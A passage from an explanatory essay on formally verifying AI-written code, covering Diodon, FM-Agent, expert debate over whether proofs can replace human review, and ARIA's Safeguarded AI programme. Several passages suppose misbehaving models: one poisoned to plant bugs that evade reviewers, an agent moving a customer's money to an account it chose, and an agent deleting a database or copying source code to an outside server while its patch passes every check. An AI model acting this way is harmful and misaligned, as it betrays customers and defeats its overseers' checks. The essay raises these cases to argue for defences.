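Their method, Diodon, divides the program into a core, which sets up and uses the keys, and the application, which is everything else. Three kinds of check then fit together:

- A separation-logic verifier called Gobra proves that the core is memory-safe and sends only the messages that the security protocol allows. The permissions for those messages come from an abstract model of the protocol that another tool, Tamarin, has proved secure.
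- An automatic analysis follows the keys through the whole program. It raises an alarm if a key could influence a file, a network message or a system call that isn't part of the protocol.
- Other automatic analyses check that the application respects what the core's proof assumes. For example, the application must not write to the core's internal data, even through an alias, or pass the core two arguments that refer to the same memory.

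The 750-line core needed 3,825 lines of specification and proof annotations, of which Tamarin generated 1,064. At that ratio, annotating the entire program would take more than half a million lines. The core's proof took less than three person-months, and the whole project, including the protocol model and the work on the analyses, took less than seven. All the checks together run in about seven and a half minutes on a laptop.

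Arquint and colleagues planted bugs to test the checks. When they logged the core's internal data after the keys were in place, the analysis that tracks keys flagged it. When they made the core send a secret key unencrypted, Gobra rejected the proof. The work also exposed two real faults in unreleased versions. One allowed a man-in-the-middle attack on a session, and the other was a data race between two threads of the core, which a test would have caught only with very precise timing.

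For the bank, the core would be the 20 functions that handle money. An analysis would check that the other 980 change balances only by calling those functions, and an agent could then edit the 980 without writing contracts. Nobody has tested Diodon on a stream of AI-written changes, but seven and a half minutes is less than Facebook allowed Infer for each change.

This approach restricts what the core's contracts can require. The automatic analyses can check that two pointers differ, but not that a number is small enough or an array long enough. They couldn't check that unverified callers meet a precondition such as "n is at most a's balance", so transfer would have to check the balance itself and return an error if it is too low. Similarly, the core of the AWS program compares one number at run time to make sure that callers use its functions in the right order.

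The guarantee for the AWS program also has gaps. Some analyses raised false alarms, which the researchers dismissed after reading the code. Their tool couldn't yet check one of the conditions, which concerns application functions that the core calls back. They also assume that the application has no data races and doesn't misuse certain features of Go, such as raw pointers or calls to C code. An agent can add one of those features in a single line, so a team that relied on Diodon should at least search each change for them. Arquint and colleagues suggest adding such a check.

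The protected property is also narrow, because the application may do anything that doesn't depend on a key. A patch that deleted every file on the customer's machine would pass, because deleting files reveals nothing about the session. To prevent that, someone would have to specify what the application may delete and find an analysis that can enforce that limit.

AI is already making the core easier to verify. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents wrote more than three million lines of Lean proof covering the messaging app Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. Such a proof doesn't stop another part of an app from logging a message after decrypting it, so the rest of the code is still worth analyzing.

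### Contracts in plain English

For most of the bank's 980 other functions, neither a proof about the core nor an analyser checks that the function does what it is meant to do. *FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) has an AI model write a contract in English for every function and then reason about the code in the style of Hoare logic.

The model bases each function's contract on what its callers need as well as on its own code, because a contract that only describes buggy code will include the bug. It starts with the functions that nothing else calls and works down to the functions they use. If several callers use the same function, its contract has to satisfy all of them.

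One example comes from a C compiler that Claude wrote. A function in it checks whether a word is a reserved keyword in C. To save time, the function first rejects any word that doesn't begin with one of 16 letters. A model that wrote the function's contract from this code alone included the 16-letter rule, but the contract derived from its callers requires the function to recognise every keyword in the C standards.

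The model then works through the code, noting what must be true after each block. At the point where the function rejects a word, the model has established only that the word doesn't begin with one of the 16 letters. The word could still be a keyword, so the model flags a possible bug. It then writes a small C program containing the keyword "nullptr", which begins with a letter outside the 16, and the compiler fails to recognise the keyword. FM-Agent reports a bug only if one of up to ten such test programs triggers it.

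Ding and colleagues ran FM-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on four systems of 11,000 to 143,000 lines that coding agents had written: the compiler, a machine-learning framework, an operating-system kernel and a database engine. FM-Agent found 522 new bugs, 339 of them in the compiler, in about two days, using 3.4 billion tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The developers had already tested at least three of the four systems. One bug was an unwanted side effect in the kernel, which increased its process counter even when it failed to create a process.

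A simpler version of FM-Agent found only 57 bugs in the compiler. It took its contracts from the code and asked the model directly whether the code met them. Because it dropped both the contracts from callers and the step-by-step reasoning, the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

FM-Agent looks for bugs but doesn't guarantee that a function that passes is correct. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this, but don't estimate how many bugs it misses. In a preliminary test, the model predicted the output of short functions correctly in 438 of 444 cases. At that error rate per step, nearly a quarter of its 20-step arguments would contain a mistake. The test programs filter out most false alarms, but no similar check catches an argument that wrongly clears a function. Where the system has no reference program to compare with, even a confirmed bug may be a false alarm if the English contract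 is wrong. FM-Agent also handles only sequential code, so it wouldn't look for the lost payment when two threads run transfer at once.

FM-Agent could still fill a gap in review. If an agent stops transfer from crashing by making it return early, and the shop then ships an unpaid order, Infer can't detect the mistake. FM-Agent could work out from the shipping code that a successful call to transfer must mean the customer has paid. Callers show less about what a function must leave unchanged. No caller of transfer needs the usage counter to stay the same, so a contract derived this way would probably allow the extra write to it.

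After a change, FM-Agent uses the request, taken from a prompt or a commit message, to look for functions that the agent should have changed but didn't. Suppose the bank's agent adds the fee but forgets to update the yearly tax summary. FM-Agent might use the request to add the fee to the summary's contract, and then find that the unchanged code no longer meets it. It rechecks functions with new code or new contracts, and the callers of those with new contracts. Ding and colleagues evaluated FM-Agent on whole systems, so it isn't yet clear how well this works for single changes.

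### Will proofs replace human reviewers?

Kleppmann expects proofs to replace much of the human review of AI-written code, mainly for economic reasons. Proving the 8,700 lines of C in the operating-system kernel seL4 correct took 20 person-years, or about half a day per line. For most software, bugs cost less than such a proof would. AI makes proofs far cheaper and also produces more code that needs them. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and imagines programmers ignoring AI-written code as they now ignore the machine code a compiler produces.

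De Moura adds a security argument. A person introduced the OpenSSL bug Heartbleed by accident, yet it survived two years of code review and exposed the private data of millions of users. An attacker who tampered with a model's training data could make the model plant bugs designed to get past reviewers and tests. A specification that people wrote independently of the model would still define what the code has to do. De Moura also wants the verifier to come from someone other than the company that supplies the coding AI, since that company would have a conflict of interest.

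Gavran (2026) argues in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* that coding agents leave people with a gap in their understanding of their programs, and that this is one reason for the new interest in verification. Reading the code is a weaker safeguard if the reader doesn't know how the rest of the program works. But someone who doesn't understand the program will also find it harder to judge its contracts.

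The comparison with compilers only partly holds. People can ignore machine code because the source program specifies everything the machine code should do, but the contract for the bank's fee specifies only which data may change and two facts about the balances. A contract that let people ignore the code entirely would have to cover every fee, country and error message, and might be as long as the code.

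De Moura suggests a shortcut for such cases. A person and an AI write a simple, slow program that is obviously correct, and the AI then writes a fast one and proves the two equivalent. This should work well for calculating fees, where the simple program could be a readable list of rules. It helps less with side effects, because the simple program would need its own model of the database and the email service.

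Tolmach and Klaus accept that AI has made proofs much easier to produce, but doubt that it can supply the models and specifications on its own. They describe how researchers asked Claude for a formal model of part of Etcd, a widely used database, and got back essentially the model from the appendix of a well-known research paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Tolmach and Klaus would prefer to translate code with a fixed set of rules, because correcting a mistake in a rule fixes every translation that uses it, whereas correcting an AI's translation fixes only that one.

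Keles worries about the word "verified". When only a few specialists verified software, their reputations and years of peer review gave people some assurance that the proved properties were worth proving, and even those systems had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of supposedly verified software by a thousand, and peer review can't grow that fast. The remedy is to name the proved properties each time. After the fee change, for example, the bank's review tool could display "changes only the listed fields and keeps the total of the three balances" rather than label transfer "verified", so that the engineer remembers that nobody has proved anything about the size of the fee.

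Keles also points out that people can check a bug report much more easily than a claim of correctness. If a tool reports that transfers to some country are free, the engineer can try one. A theorem covers every input, so trying a single case can't confirm it, and a mistake in one of its definitions can undermine all of it. This is a good reason to keep tests and bug-finding tools such as FM-Agent even for functions that have proofs.

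The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kleppmann concedes that the difficulty will move to the specification, and thinks that AI can help to write it. An AI might lose something when it translates between English and formal language, but Kleppmann calls this "a manageable risk". In SWE-Proof, Claude Opus 4.8's specifications often left out required behaviour, so the risk was not yet under control earlier this year, at least for specifications of full behaviour. De Moura replies that wrong assumptions are exposed when the proof fails. This works for assumptions that the code contradicts, but not for requirements that nobody stated. A post on kirancodes.me describes one such requirement, a missing size check in lean-zip, a library that de Moura presents as a success.

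Kleppmann and de Moura are more convincing about limits on side effects and simple invariants, which people can read and for which AI can now do much of the proving, but Tolmach and Klaus are more convincing about everything a customer would call the function's purpose. A bank could reasonably stop reading the bodies of well-specified functions in its core and keep reviewing the rest.

Reviewing only the contracts also works only if people read them. De Moura quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who described accepting every AI-written change without looking at it. An engineer who gets 200 one-line requests a day to extend "modifies" lines could fall into the same habit. The bank should count these requests and treat a rising number as a sign that its contracts are badly designed or that its agents ask for more than they need.

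The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public funder, is paying for work on both halves of the problem through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme has a budget of about £60 million, according to its director Nora Ammann's profile at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. In May 2026, Ammann set out a new plan for the programme in *Safeguarded AI*. AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, so the programme moved £18 million from training models to building tools.

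ARIA wants a database of programs, specifications and proofs that many AI agents can search and extend at once. Current proof systems store text files for people to read. The database could reject a change without a valid proof, and it would recheck only what the change affects.

Ammann writes that as AI does more of the proving, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore also funds tools that help people state what they want and show them edge cases and hidden assumptions before they approve a specification. For the fee, such a tool might show the engineer the question "What should happen if the country isn't on the list?" That question would have prevented the fault that passed all five steps. The programme runs until the end of 2027. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann acknowledges that getting specifications and assumptions right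 for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

### What no contract can oversee

Verification doesn't show whether a change was a good idea. If a manager asks for a fee that falls mainly on poor customers who send money to their families, the agent can implement it correctly and every proof will succeed. If someone asks the agent to remove a fraud check, the contract changes with the code, and the verifier checks the code against the new contract just as strictly. De Moura notes that the specification of a medical device or a voting system contains value judgements, and that publishing it lets others inspect those judgements but doesn't settle them. ARIA also funds research on how the people affected by a system could help decide what its specifications should require.

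A contract also doesn't control who calls a function or why. An agent with a password that lets it make payments could call the verified transfer function to move 500 from a customer's account to one it chose. The call would satisfy the contract, because the total stays the same and only permitted fields change. The bank needs a separate rule about who may order a payment. A verifier could check that the transfer function enforces this rule, but not that someone with the right password has an honest purpose.

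Much of what a coding agent does never appears in the code it submits. While it works, it may run commands, install packages, read configuration files that contain passwords, or connect to live services. An agent could delete a customer database while testing its patch, or copy the source code to an outside server, and still submit a patch that passes every check.

The bank can limit these actions with ordinary security measures, such as having the agent work on an isolated machine with invented customer data and no internet access, and giving it only the passwords that the task requires. These measures follow the same principle as a "modifies" line, but the operating system, the network or the database enforces them while the agent runs. They need no proof about the agent's code, and they still apply if the agent ignores its instructions. Like a contract, they depend on someone choosing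 the permissions well.

Some problems will appear only after the bank releases the change. Ammann's plan includes monitors that compare a running system with the mathematical model behind its proofs. At the bank, a monitor could add up the balances every night. If the total had changed without a deposit or withdrawal to explain it, either something outside the verified code had written to the accounts or one of the proof's assumptions was wrong.
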